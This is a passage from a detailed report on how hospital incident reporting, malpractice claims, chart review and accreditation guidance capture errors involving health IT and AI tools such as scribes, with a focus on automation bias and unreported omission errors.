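Coding could widen the gap further. In the Pennsylvania study, the classifier found an estimated 57% of relevant reports overall but only about 14% of those tagged "not alerted". At those rates, the analyst would have about 11 commission reports and probably no omission reports. These numbers are rough because the 14% comes from very few reports and the tag does not cover every omission error.

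In this example, each commission report represents 50 errors and each omission report represents 500, but an analyst with only the reports could not know that.

### What other sources can catch

The sources below differ mainly in whether anyone had to notice the error at the time.

| Source | Who has to notice the event | Can it find omissions? | Can it give a rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Staff, usually soon afterward | Rarely | No |
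| Malpractice claims | The patient or family, often much later | Yes, if the harm is serious | No |
| Chart review | Nobody | Yes, if a standard defines what should have happened | Yes |
| Triggers in record data | Nobody | Yes, for events that a rule can describe | Yes |
| Simulation | Nobody | Yes | Only under test conditions |

In *Electronic health record-related events in medical malpractice claims*, Graber, Siegal and colleagues (2019) searched the malpractice insurer CRICO's claims database for cases coded in 2012 and 2013. They found 248 that involved health IT, less than 1% of the total, and classified the user and system factors in each. Of these cases, 146 came from outpatient care. Medication errors and complications of treatment each led to 31% of the cases, and diagnostic errors led to 28%.

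More than 80% of the cases involved moderate or severe harm, compared with about 0.5% of the EHR reports in Pennsylvania's 2012 data. This difference is expected, since few people sue over an error that did little harm. The "less than 1%" figure is no better as a rate than a count of incident reports, because a case qualifies only if the file shows that health IT played a part.

Both users and systems contributed to many claims. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*, which draws on this study and another analysis of CRICO's data, reports user-related factors in about two-thirds of claims involving electronic health records and system factors in 40–60%.

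Claims are better than incident reports at revealing missed diagnoses. In *Identifying Electronic Health Record Contributions to Diagnostic Error in Ambulatory Settings*, Krevat, Samuel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 238 claims from the same insurer. The claims had closed between 2015 and 2021, and coders had linked each one to both diagnosis and the electronic record. Two physicians read a summary of each claim, confirmed that 199 concerned diagnosis, and judged that the record system had potentially contributed to the error in 122. Of these, 87 (71%) involved a missed or delayed diagnosis, and 112 involved the testing stage.

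A missed diagnosis is a typical result of an omission error. Nobody has a reason to look back through the record at the original visit, but a patient who learns of a disease a year late does. However, the summaries do not show whether a doctor was relying on the software for a prompt, and in 33 of the 199 claims the physicians could not tell whether the record system had contributed.

Claims can also overrepresent the opposite of automation bias, in which people fail to follow the software. In *Malpractice claimed calls within the Swedish Healthcare Direct*, a study of claims about a telephone advice service, the most common error was a nurse's failure to follow the decision support software. Because the service stresses using that software, a nurse who didn't follow it is easy to criticize, while one who followed its bad advice would have a better defense.

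Chart reviewers can find errors that nobody noticed, as the Australian audits did, but the work is slow. For *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*, Trujillo, Wang and colleagues (2025) had experts review 300 ambulance charts of children in cardiac arrest. A two-page chart took over ten minutes to review, and two people read each one, so the set took roughly 100 hours.

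The researchers then tested a system in which a language model extracts facts such as weight, dose and time, and fixed rules decide whether an error occurred. It took less than a minute per chart. It found 31 of 34 overdoses of epinephrine, a drug used to restart the heart, with 4 false alarms, and 60 of 68 delays in giving the drug, with 18 false alarms. The delays are more interesting here because they involve something that did not happen on time. A rule can detect a delay if the chart has the times and a guideline sets a limit, here ten minutes from arrival. The chart would not show whether anyone had been waiting for a computer to prompt them.

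A trigger is a rule that searches record data for signs of error. Sittig and colleagues mention the "retract-and-reorder" tool, which looks for orders that a clinician cancels and soon re-enters for another patient. It finds wrong-patient orders that the clinician caught, so it would miss uncaught errors and omissions. The monitor that detected the four-day imaging failure was a simple trigger for missing alerts, and it worked because the normal number of alerts was known and large. A rule that normally fires twice a month could fail for weeks before anyone could distinguish the failure from chance.

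Record data could provide some evidence of reliance. For the amiodarone fault, an analyst could compare how often doctors ordered thyroid tests in three groups: patients treated before the reminder existed, patients whose reminder worked, and patients whose reminder had silently stopped. If testing was lower in the third group than in the second, the reminder had been useful, and if it was also lower than in the first, doctors had probably come to depend on the reminder. The analyst would have to allow for other changes in practice over those years. Wright and colleagues estimated how many alerts were missing but not how many tests were missed, so their results do not answer this question.

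Re-creating an order in a test system, as Raban and colleagues did, can show which options and defaults the prescriber faced. Neither this method nor the test orders in Schiff and colleagues' study show whether a clinician relied on the software. Controlled experiments can measure reliance, but their participants know that no real patient is at risk.

### Would more reporting solve the problem?

One could object that the missing events would appear in the database if staff had more time, less fear and a simpler form. Sittig and colleagues propose a mandatory, blame-free national or international system for reporting serious health IT events. It would be modeled on aviation's near-miss reporting, and dedicated experts would investigate the events.

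Such a system would help with filing, but it could not produce reports of events nobody noticed. If everyone in the illustration reported every event they had linked to the system, there would be 200 commission reports and 20 omission reports, still a tenfold difference. If staff at the Sydney teaching hospitals had reported every potentially harmful prescribing error they noticed, the number of reports would have risen from 7 to 118, but the other 421 errors would still have gone unreported.

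Better questions on the form could improve the linking step. If a question such as "Did you expect an alert?" raised linking for omissions from 20% to 50%, the two omission reports would become five. The remaining fourfold gap would be entirely due to people noticing omissions less often.

A legal duty does not guarantee reports either. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 harm events they had captured, but hospitals reported five. Of 48 captured events with enough information to judge, hospitals investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. More reports would add to the backlog of uninvestigated events unless hospitals also had more people to investigate them.

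Defenders of incident reporting reply that reports are meant for learning rather than for counting events. Macrae (2016) notes that the reports which launched the modern patient safety field stressed learning from critical incidents, and describes continuing confusion about what reporting systems are for. In HHS OIG's earlier review, hospital administrators said they knew the reports gave an incomplete picture of how often events occurred, but relied on them mainly because they valued staff accounts. The defenders' reply is a good one for events that get reported. In the Dilantin case, a single narrative showed how a drop-down list and a cabinet screen led to the wrong drug, and *A qualitative, multi-framework methodology for analysing health information technology–related patient safety incidents* cites a series of studies that turned such narratives into practical safety strategies.

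But a hospital needs at least one report to learn from. Suppose a single hospital has 100 commission errors and 100 omission errors in a year, with the same reporting chances as in the illustration. The probability that it receives no report at all is

(1 − 0.02)^100 ≈ 13% for commission errors

(1 − 0.002)^100 ≈ 82% for omission errors

In most years, then, the hospital would have no written account of an omission to study. If its managers chose which problem to fix first by the number of reports they received, they would also be relying on counts, whether they meant to or not.

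Hospitals can find some unreported omissions by checking the software instead of relying on incident reports. If monitoring shows that an alert did not fire for four days, staff can list the patients it should have covered, check what care those patients missed, and ask the clinicians whether they had been expecting a warning, while they still remember.

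## Recording incidents that involve machine learning and generative AI

Few incident reports so far attribute an error to AI. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2025) searched PA-PSRS for events in which AI had contributed to a problem or helped prevent or detect one. Its analysis covers a limited sample of reports and gives no counts. The AI in these reports mostly monitored patients who might leave their beds, interpreted data from monitoring devices, read images such as X-rays and CT scans, or took dictation for notes.

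In most of the reports, AI had caught a problem or staff were using it to prevent one. Often the software detected an important finding on an image that a person had missed. In other cases it warned that a patient was about to get out of bed, but staff could not get there before the patient fell. Only a few reports described AI as contributing to the event. Some of these involved a misread image. In another, a new program for a monitoring device produced so many notifications that staff were reportedly slow to identify an urgent finding, which is closer to alarm fatigue than to automation bias.

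This does not mean that AI prevents more errors than it causes. Its successes are easier to report than its failures. When software finds a fracture that a radiologist overlooked, the radiologist's miss is reportable, and the report can include the software's catch. When both overlook the fracture, any report looks like that of any other missed fracture.

Rebecca Jones, who directs data science and research at the Authority, said in the Betsy Lehman Center interview *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data* that it is unclear whether rejecting an inappropriate AI recommendation counts as an event, and that clinicians may see it as a normal part of using the software. When these cases go unreported, researchers who study automation bias lose useful evidence of clinicians checking the output and finding it wrong.

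The Authority gives several reasons its search may have missed events. Reporters may not write "AI" or name the product, may not know that the software contains AI, or may not understand how it contributed and so leave out important details. A clinician may also follow a wrong recommendation without anyone noticing the error until much later. By then, the supplier may have updated the software and the clinician may not remember what was on the screen. Following a wrong recommendation is a commission error, so the missing reports probably include many of those most relevant to automation bias.

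The Authority now asks staff to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the narrative, name the product, and describe the context, contributing factors and outcome. This should help keyword searches find more of the relevant reports, but only for events in which the reporter knew about the AI. A rise in Pennsylvania's AI reports after October 2025 could therefore result from the new instructions alone.

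### Scribe errors that patients found

Some of the most specific accounts of AI errors from the past year came from patients in England and concern AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note or the letter to the patient. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes cases collected by Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog. One patient was wrongly told that they had demyelination, a kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis, because the scribe had dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination". Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. A third wrote that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

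In the demyelination case, whoever approved the text could have found the error by checking it against the original result. The published account does not identify that person or describe what they read, so an analyst could grade the decision as at most "consistent with" automation bias.

These cases cannot show how common such errors are. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) drew on 44 stories from a survey that people chose to answer, and some were about consent rather than mistakes. Healthwatch England also notes that it is unclear whether AI scribes' notes are more or less accurate than clinicians' own. But the stories do include errors that a health professional missed and a patient noticed.

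Patients may also not connect an error with a scribe. In Healthwatch England's separate poll, nearly 90% of the 2,795 people with an appointment in the past year were unaware of a scribe being used. Many of those appointments probably involved no scribe, but some patients may not have been told that one was used.

It is unclear where staff should report a scribe error. Stanciuc writes that the MHRA has not classified AI scribes as medical devices. But a year earlier, Brendan Delaney of Imperial College London said that most products in common use were registered in the lowest-risk device class, as Nolan (2025) reports in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*. An analyst in England should therefore search both the general incident system and the MHRA's reports. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) argue in *AI Scribes* that scribes have spread partly because they fall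 outside traditional device rules, and suggest mandatory incident reporting for generative medical AI as one possible response.

### A classification for generative AI

The older classifications have no categories for fluent AI-generated text that omits or invents information. In *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI* (2025), Hose, Handley and colleagues proposed a scheme with two stages, input and output, and specific error types in each. They tried it on a chatbot that answers patients' questions and on an AI scribe.

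The chatbot made 45 errors in response to 27 medical questions. Omissions were the most common type, at 42%, and the researchers rated a quarter of all the errors as highly significant for care. The scribe made 66 errors in 11 simulated visits, and 83% of them were omissions. The researchers rated 55% of the scribe's errors as having low significance and 45% as moderate. Both trials tested the output categories, so they show little about how well the input categories work.

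The scribe trial appears to use the same data as one of the two products tested in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), which involved several of the same researchers. They turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher read the patient's part and a medical resident read the physician's while the scribe listened. Two residents read each script for each product, which produced 22 notes per product. The 66 errors therefore average three per note.

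Biro and colleagues sorted the output errors into four types.

| Output error | Meaning | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The note leaves out key information | 55 | 33 |
| Addition | The note includes inappropriate or irrelevant information that the model added | 3 | 7 |
| Wrong output | The note contains an incorrect statement | 4 | 6 |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | The text is correct but does not suit the clinical context | 4 | 15 |

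Across both products, 31 of the 44 notes (70%) had at least one error. Biro and colleagues suggest that omissions may be the hardest type of error to catch. A physician can recognize a wrong statement by reading it, but has to remember the conversation to notice an omission. Remembering gets harder if the physician reviews the notes after seeing several more patients.

In the scribe studies, "omission" means content the software left out, but in research on automation bias it means a person's failure to act. By the automation bias definitions, a physician who signs an incomplete note makes a commission error, because the note is wrong output. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* also uses "commission" differently, for wrong content written by the software. Coders should name the output error and the person's error separately.

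The output categories also differ between studies. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians reviewed 356 notes from real visits for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a study protocol, has seven categories, one of which covers factual errors and explicitly includes allergy information. In its test, the vision-enabled scribe recorded a patient's allergy to prawns as "nil known". This would count as a wrong output under Biro and colleagues' definitions and as a factual error under the discharge protocol, but a blank allergy field would count as an omission under both. Analysts should match the definitions before comparing counts from these studies.

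An AI scribe converts sound into a transcript and then turns the transcript into a draft note, so the finished note may not show where an error began. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* gives the example of software that assigns words to the wrong speaker, so that a clinician's question becomes the patient's statement. If the hospital has kept the transcript, a coder can check whether the error was already there.

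### A hypothetical case: the missing allergy

Suppose a patient tells a physician about a severe reaction to penicillin that is not yet in the record. An AI scribe omits the reaction from its draft note, and the physician signs it right after the visit. A week later a colleague prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, and no allergy warning appears. A pharmacist asks the patient about allergies and stops the prescription.

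Under the generative AI classification, the scribe's mistake is an omission at the output stage. This code is correct but describes only the draft, so the reason the physician's review missed the omission needs a second code. The table shows how the second code changes with the physician's explanation while the first stays the same.

| Physician's explanation | Code for the output | Code for the review |
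|---|---|---|
| Assumed the scribe had captured everything and did not check | Omission | Reliance on the scribe ("stated") |
| Read the draft carefully but had forgotten the allergy | Omission | Lapse of memory |
| Added the allergy but saved the wrong version | Omission | Slip |
| Did not know that the draft needed checking | Omission | Lack of knowledge |
| No explanation in the report | Omission | "Consistent with" reliance |

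In the last row, the physician had just heard about the allergy, so the first three steps of the reading test are met and only the fourth remains open.

The colleague's decision needs a separate assessment. Prescribing amoxicillin because no warning appeared would be an omission error if the colleague could have learned of the allergy some other way, such as by asking the patient. If the report does not record whether the colleague and patient spoke, the grade is "cannot tell". The scribe's omission could therefore have led to a commission error by the physician and an omission error by the colleague, and neither would appear in a database that recorded only the first code.

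A real case resembles the third row. Nolan describes a healthy man in his twenties in London who received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening. An AI tool called Annie, which summarizes incoming documents for GP practices, had produced a record that falsely listed type 2 diabetes, likely angina and several drugs with doses. The man had recently gone to hospital with tonsillitis, which the summary did not mention, and the document's address was a "Health Hospital" in "Health City".

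An NHS representative said that a staff member had spotted the mistake and begun to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. If that account is right, the reviewer did not trust the output and the error was a slip. The representative called it a "one-off case of human error", which describes the failed review but leaves out the diagnoses the software invented. If the reporting form allowed only one cause, an analyst might never learn about them.

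A person or an automated process then presumably used the false record to invite the man to the screening. He and a nurse traced the mistake at a routine blood test. The account does not show how the invitation came about, so there is not enough information to grade that decision.

### How often physicians miss errors in AI drafts

Raj Ratwani quoted a figure of 75% for physicians who missed an error in an AI-drafted reply. It probably comes from *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, a 2025 simulation by Biro and others in *npj Digital Medicine*. The figure is the highest of four results rather than the average.

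Researchers asked 20 primary care physicians to review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and edit them before sending. Four drafts contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled a drug name, and one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. Another missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

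epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 physicians (65% to 75%) failed to deal adequately with each error. Only five caught the missed ketoacidosis, which matches Ratwani's figure. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that each physician missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one corrected all four.

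Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits. Since 65% to 75% missed each error, 20% to 40% must have edited the draft without correcting the error. In many systems, incident analysts can check whether a clinician edited a draft. A lack of edits may suggest a superficial review, but clinicians can also edit a draft without reviewing it thoroughly.

The researchers considered automation bias as a possible explanation, along with confirmation bias, burnout and a failure to think of alternatives once the draft seemed plausible. They also thought the 14 good drafts might have made physicians less vigilant. In the survey afterward, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

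The simulation had no group of physicians who wrote replies without drafts, so it does not show how much the AI added to the errors. Some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis without a draft, as many of Lyell and colleagues' students missed errors without alerts. The result is still strong evidence that a physician's approval does not make a draft safe. The simulation included only 20 physicians and four errors, so the percentages could easily differ elsewhere.

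Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers found that physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would need to write the replies themselves. A physician with a full inbox therefore has a reason to edit a draft too little, even if they don't trust it much.

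### AI flags in hospital reporting systems

Some hospitals have started to record AI involvement on their reporting forms. At a March 2026 event covered by Healthcare Innovation, Nicoleta Economou described the approach at Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms. Duke is adding a flag to its existing safety reporting system so that staff can indicate that AI or an algorithm was involved. A separate inbox is for problems that are not safety events. Clinical reviewers who understand AI help examine the reports and work with the people responsible for the software to find the causes.

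MedStar Health also lets staff mark a possible AI safety issue in its event reporting system. Ratwani, who works at MedStar, called this "a weak solution" that would not catch much, because frontline staff may attribute a problem to something other than the AI. Experience with older health IT supports this view. When a Canadian health organization asked whether a computer was involved, staff answered yes only about once a week.

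A flag is still useful for events that staff do recognize, and Ratwani accepts that hospitals need some immediate way to report them. MedStar is working toward regular testing of its AI tools, modeled on the Leapfrog Group's tests of order entry systems. Such testing can find faults that no one has noticed.

Duke's use of specialist reviewers may matter more than the flag. Economou pointed out that AI can repeat an error across many patients and clinicians, and that many health systems have no consistent way to link an event to a specific AI system. A reviewer who knows which departments use an AI scribe could recognize that three apparently unrelated reports of missing allergies have the same source.

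### The Medicare activity

Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for people over 65, now gives clinicians a reason to add an AI field. Its Merit-based Incentive Payment System adjusts clinicians' payments based partly on their performance on "improvement activities" they choose from a list. The *2026 PFS Final Rule QCDR and Qualified Registries Fact Sheet*, from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, includes "Patient Safety in Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)" among three new activities for 2026. Performance in 2026 affects payments in 2028.

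MDinteractive, a company that helps clinicians report their data, reproduces the requirements on its page *2026 MIPS IA_PSPA_34*. Participants must add a field for "AI-attributable events" to their safety reporting system. They also need one procedure for identifying harm linked to AI and another for preventing it in future. The description includes near misses, but according to the list of required evidence, the procedures should "ideally" cover them.

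The definition of AI covers "any electronic tool that is being used to support clinical decision making", which is broad enough that it could include an ordinary drug interaction alert with no machine learning. This breadth has some advantages for studying automation bias, since people can rely on simple software as easily as on a language model. But a clinic that follows the definition literally could report many more "AI" events than a Pennsylvania hospital that uses the term in its usual sense, even if both have the same software and the same errors.

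The activity is also optional. Most clinicians choose two improvement activities and carry out each for at least 90 consecutive days, according to MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS rules*. The required evidence is the field and the procedures, so a clinic could apparently qualify without receiving any reports. The number of participating clinics will therefore be a poor measure of how many AI events anyone has recorded.

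### ECRI's rankings and reporting network

ECRI ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first among its health technology hazards for 2026. The ranking is an expert judgment about which risks deserve attention, not a count of incidents. According to ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, staff choose topics through a review that draws on incident investigations, reporting databases and device tests.

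One of ECRI's examples came from its own test. Staff asked a chatbot whether they could place the return electrode for electrosurgery, which carries current safely out of the body, over a patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot wrongly approved the placement, which could cause burns. No clinician followed the advice, so this is not a case of automation bias. But ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, warned about over-reliance, saying that people may accept a chatbot's answer unchecked if it seems useful and certain, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care* (2026).

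A second ECRI ranking, of patient safety concerns more generally, put AI in diagnosis first for 2026. The fifth item in ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care* was a lack of recognition and reporting of harm, which is one reason such a ranking cannot rely on reports alone.

In August 2026 ECRI expanded its free, confidential problem reporting network to cover suspected AI errors, including those caught before they reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report and shares its findings with the person who submitted it, so its analysts can ask what that person saw and expected.

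ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Eleven people (about 9%) reported an AI error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These are percentages of respondents, so they do not measure how often AI makes errors. The "unsure" group is probably the most informative result, because even safety specialists often could not tell whether they had seen an AI error.

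### What a report should record

A flag shows that someone suspected AI was involved, but an analyst needs more information to judge whether anyone relied on it. The table lists the most useful fields, with possible answers for the hypothetical allergy case. The fifth row repeats the question suggested earlier for the last step of the reading test.

| Field | Possible answer | What it helps to establish |
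|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | Name of the scribe, version and date of the last update | Whether other reports concern the same fault |
| What the tool displayed | A draft note with no mention of the allergy | Step 1: wrong output or missing warning |
| What the user did | Signed the draft without changes | Step 2: acted accordingly |
| What else was available | The patient had described the allergy minutes earlier | Step 3: other information available |
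| What the user expected | The scribe would include any allergy mentioned | Step 4: reliance fits best |
| How the error surfaced | A pharmacist asked the patient about allergies a week later | Which check worked, and how long the error lasted |

Few reporters could fill in all of this from memory. The software should supply the tool's name and version automatically, especially since suppliers can update or retrain the model behind a scribe, as Coiera and Fraile-Navarro point out. The hospital should also keep the original draft, because the signed note alone does not show whether the scribe omitted the allergy or the physician deleted it.

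Recording how an error was discovered can also show who failed to notice it. The Patient Safety Authority's October 2025 newsletter describes a case, not involving AI, in which a nurse realized that a pager was not receiving alarms for a patient with an abnormal heart rhythm. The nurse tested the unit's other pagers and found that none worked. The fault affected the whole hospital, but no other unit had reported it because none had noticed. A report that recorded only "pager system failure" would omit that staff elsewhere had been taking the silence as normal.

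Adding six fields to every form would probably reduce the number of reports. A hospital could instead keep the initial form short and have a reviewer complete the extra fields within a few days when an AI error is suspected. In the allergy case, the reviewer would need to speak to both the pharmacist and the physician. The pharmacist, who is most likely to file the report, knows how the error surfaced but not why the physician signed the note.

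## What the Joint Commission advises hospitals to do

The Joint Commission is an independent nonprofit that sets standards for US health care and accredits or certifies more than 20,000 organizations and programs. It also collects reports of sentinel events, its term for patient safety events that result in death or serious harm. It has used incident reports to advise hospitals about health IT, and in 2025 it extended its advice to AI.

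### How sentinel events reach the Joint Commission

*Investigations of Health IT–related Deaths, Serious Injuries or Unsafe Conditions* (Castro, Buczkowski and colleagues, 2015) describes how the Joint Commission handles sentinel events. An accredited organization must respond to every sentinel event with a root cause analysis, a structured investigation of what led to the event, but reporting the event to the Joint Commission is voluntary. If a hospital reports one, a nurse or human factors engineer at the Joint Commission reviews the analysis, which must answer a set of 24 questions, and enters the details in a database. If the Joint Commission hears of a serious event through a complaint or the news, it checks that the hospital has investigated.

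Until 2015 the definition included the risk of death or serious injury. The later definition, quoted by the National Law Review, covers only events that reach a patient and cause death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. The database is therefore a poor source of cases in which clinicians noticed wrong output in time.

The Joint Commission publishes some of what it learns in Sentinel Event Alerts. Accredited organizations "should consider" an alert's suggestions or reasonable alternatives, so an alert is advice, unlike the accreditation standards it lists. The two main alerts on health IT are *Sentinel Event Alert 42* (2008) and *Sentinel Event Alert 54* (2015). Both have pages on the Joint Commission's website, but it is unclear whether the organization still regards them as current. A hospital should check the standards they cite against the latest accreditation manual.

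### The 2008 alert

The 2008 alert, *Safely implementing health information and converging technologies*, is about introducing new systems. Its main evidence comes from MEDMARX, where 43,372 of the 176,409 medication error records for 2006 (about 25%) listed some aspect of computer technology as a cause.

The alert's figures on harm are misleading. It attributes "most" of the harmful technology-related errors to mislabeled barcodes (5%), information management systems (2%) and confusing screens (1.5%), but these add up to only 8.5%. The percentages are more likely the share of each kind of error that caused harm. Only 20 records involved mislabeled barcodes, so 5% would be one harmful error, while 1.3% of the 3,181 errors with dispensing devices would be about 41. A hospital that followed the alert's wording would therefore address mislabeled barcodes first, even though they are the smallest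 category.

Most of the contributing factors in the alert are planning failures. Hospitals chose systems without consulting the clinicians who would use them, relied too much on the vendor's advice, or added software to a workflow that nobody had examined. Excessive alerts led clinicians to ignore important ones, and unfixed faults led to workarounds.

The Joint Commission bases its 13 suggested actions on these problems. It advises hospitals to fix their workflow before installing a system and to involve front-line staff in choosing it. It also suggests grading alerts by urgency, having a pharmacist or department review orders outside the usual limits, and protecting staff from distraction while they enter data. After installation, hospitals should keep looking for errors and near misses.

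### The 2015 alert and the analysis behind it

The 2015 alert, *Safe use of health information technology*, is broader and relies on the Joint Commission's own reports. Castro and colleagues analyzed those reports under a federal contract and later published a journal article, *The Contribution of Sociotechnical Factors to Health Information Technology–Related Sentinel Events* (2016).

Joint Commission researchers searched 3,375 sentinel event reports from January 2010 to June 2013 and found 195 that might involve health IT. After reading these in full, they concluded that health IT had contributed to 120, or 3.6% of the total. These events affected 125 patients, of whom 66 died. The most common types were medication errors (35), wrong-site surgery (23) and delays in treatment (14).

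Castro and colleagues sorted 305 contributing factors into the eight dimensions of Sittig and Singh's sociotechnical model. Meeks and colleagues had used the same model for investigations in the Veterans Affairs health system, but got very different results.

| Dimension | Sentinel events (305 factors) | Veterans Affairs (207 codes) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-computer interface | 101 (33%) | 29 (14%) |
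| Workflow and communication | 72 (24%) | 35 (17%) |
| Clinical content | 70 (23%) | 38 (18%) |
| Internal organizational features | 20 (7%) | 6 (3%) |
| People | 19 (6%) | 20 (10%) |
| Hardware and software | 18 (6%) | 76 (37%) |
| External rules and regulations | 3 (1%) | 2 (1%) |
| Measurement and monitoring | 2 (1%) | 1 (under 1%) |

The difference in hardware and software findings probably comes more from who investigated than from the systems themselves. Castro and colleagues saw no sign that IT staff or vendors had helped with the hospitals' root cause analyses, and thought this could explain why so few faults turned up in the links between systems. In contrast, the Veterans Affairs analysts had checked system logs and tried to reproduce each problem.

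Some critics objected that the alert rested on very few events, according to Health Data Management's *Critics Take Joint Commission Sentinel Events Alert to Task*. But each event came with a root cause analysis, which most reports in larger databases lack.

The recommendations fall under three headings:

- **Safety culture:** Staff should report hazards and near misses internally, preferably before anyone is harmed, and hospitals should report adverse events to an outside body such as a PSO. Hospitals should also examine every harmful event for a possible contribution from health IT, because it may not be obvious at first.
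- **Process improvement:** Hospitals should look for weaknesses in advance, for example with the SAFER Guides, a set of federal checklists for electronic records. They should test the links between systems, normally let users open only one patient's record at a time, make accidental clicks easy to correct, and track how often clinicians override alerts.
- **Leadership:** Managers should involve front-line users in planning and changing systems, consider a vendor's safety record before buying, and make changes in a controlled way.

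### Over-reliance in the alerts and in ISMP's advice

Two recommendations from 2015 are the most relevant to automation bias, though neither the 2008 alert nor the 2015 alert names it. The Joint Commission advised hospitals to cover a system's limitations in training and to have clinicians oversee the order entry and documentation they delegate. Its 2008 advice on training was to focus on how the technology will benefit patients and staff, which could encourage too much trust. The 2008 alert mentions "over-reliance" only in connection with vendors' advice, and the 2015 alert does not discuss it.

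The lack of attention to over-reliance is surprising, because the analysis behind the 2015 alert contains unusually good evidence of omission errors. Hospitals' investigations often noted that clinicians were surprised that a safeguard, such as an alarm for doses above the limit, did not exist. In some falls and suicides, clinicians had expected the record system to prompt them to assess the patient's risk, and nobody did the assessment. Others had assumed information they documented would reach the next shift.

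Some of these cases would probably be graded "stated" in the reading test, but Castro and colleagues do not report how many. Staff at one medical center they visited also mentioned "some over-reliance" on clinical decision support. The alert describes the missing safeguards only as "design or data issues relating to clinical content or decision support".

ISMP does name automation bias and argues that users' trust in a technology should closely match its reliability. It advises making the technology more reliable and helping clinicians judge how reliable it is.

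ISMP recommends failure mode and effects analysis before a hospital installs a system widely. In this analysis, a team lists the ways the system could fail and the consequences of each. ISMP also wants systems to exchange information directly, so that people have fewer chances to introduce errors. A direct link might have prevented the pharmacy's mistake in the Dilantin case. But in the enoxaparin case the link changed the start date, so hospitals need to test these connections too.

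The second part is harder because, according to research cited by ISMP, people were less likely to question automation once they thought it was right at least 70% of the time. A system could be wrong in three cases out of ten and still go unquestioned. General warnings did not protect the students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment. Specific information might work better, such as a list of high-risk drugs for which the system has no dose limit. Such a list might have helped the clinicians who expected a dose alarm.

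### The 2025 guidance on AI and the 2026 certification

In June 2025 the Joint Commission (2025) announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians. In September they released their guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It is non-binding, as Yoo, Ratican and colleagues note in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. The seven elements of the guidance are governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, event reporting, risk and bias assessment, and training. Unlike the alerts, the guidance lists "overreliance on AI" as a risk, because overreliance could weaken the role of human judgment.

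The guidance advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether they will validate it on data like the hospital's own. Once the tool is in use, staff should test it regularly and compare its outputs with known values. Tools that inform clinical decisions need more frequent checks than administrative ones, and a vendor's update may call for an extra check.

Such monitoring could help establish step 1 of the reading test, but it concerns the tool more than the people using it. The guidance doesn't advise hospitals to measure how often clinicians accept wrong output. A hospital could carefully monitor an AI scribe's accuracy and still not know that its physicians were signing notes without reading them.

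The guidance also recommends treating harm and near misses involving AI like other safety events. Hospitals should record them internally, where the new AI flags may help, and send de-identified details to an independent body such as a PSO. ECRI's problem reporting network is another option.

This outside reporting is voluntary and "blinded", meaning that it does not reveal which hospital was involved. Anonymity may matter a great deal. The Joint Commission once offered free on-site investigations of health IT sentinel events, but hospitals showed so little interest that Castro and colleagues made general visits to four medical centers instead. They attributed this to a perception that investigations were punitive, even though the Joint Commission kept them separate from accreditation. Blinding may prevent an outside analyst from asking a clinician what they expected the software to do, so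 the hospital should ask and include the answer before it removes the identifying details.

In May 2026 CHAI (2026) released playbooks for putting the guidance into practice, and in June the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*, the certification covers governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. It assesses organizations, not individual AI products, and applicants do not need Joint Commission accreditation. Event reporting is a separate element of the 2025 guidance but is not one of the certification's five areas, though it could come under monitoring. Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey network, reports in *HMH becomes first health system to earn responsible use of AI* (2026) that it was the first health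 network to earn the certification.

### Following one event through the response

One example in the 2015 alert, from ECRI, shows how a hospital might apply the advice. A clinician clicked the wrong room number and ordered a chest X-ray for the wrong patient. The clinician noticed right away and canceled the order, but the technician did not see the cancellation in time and took the X-ray.

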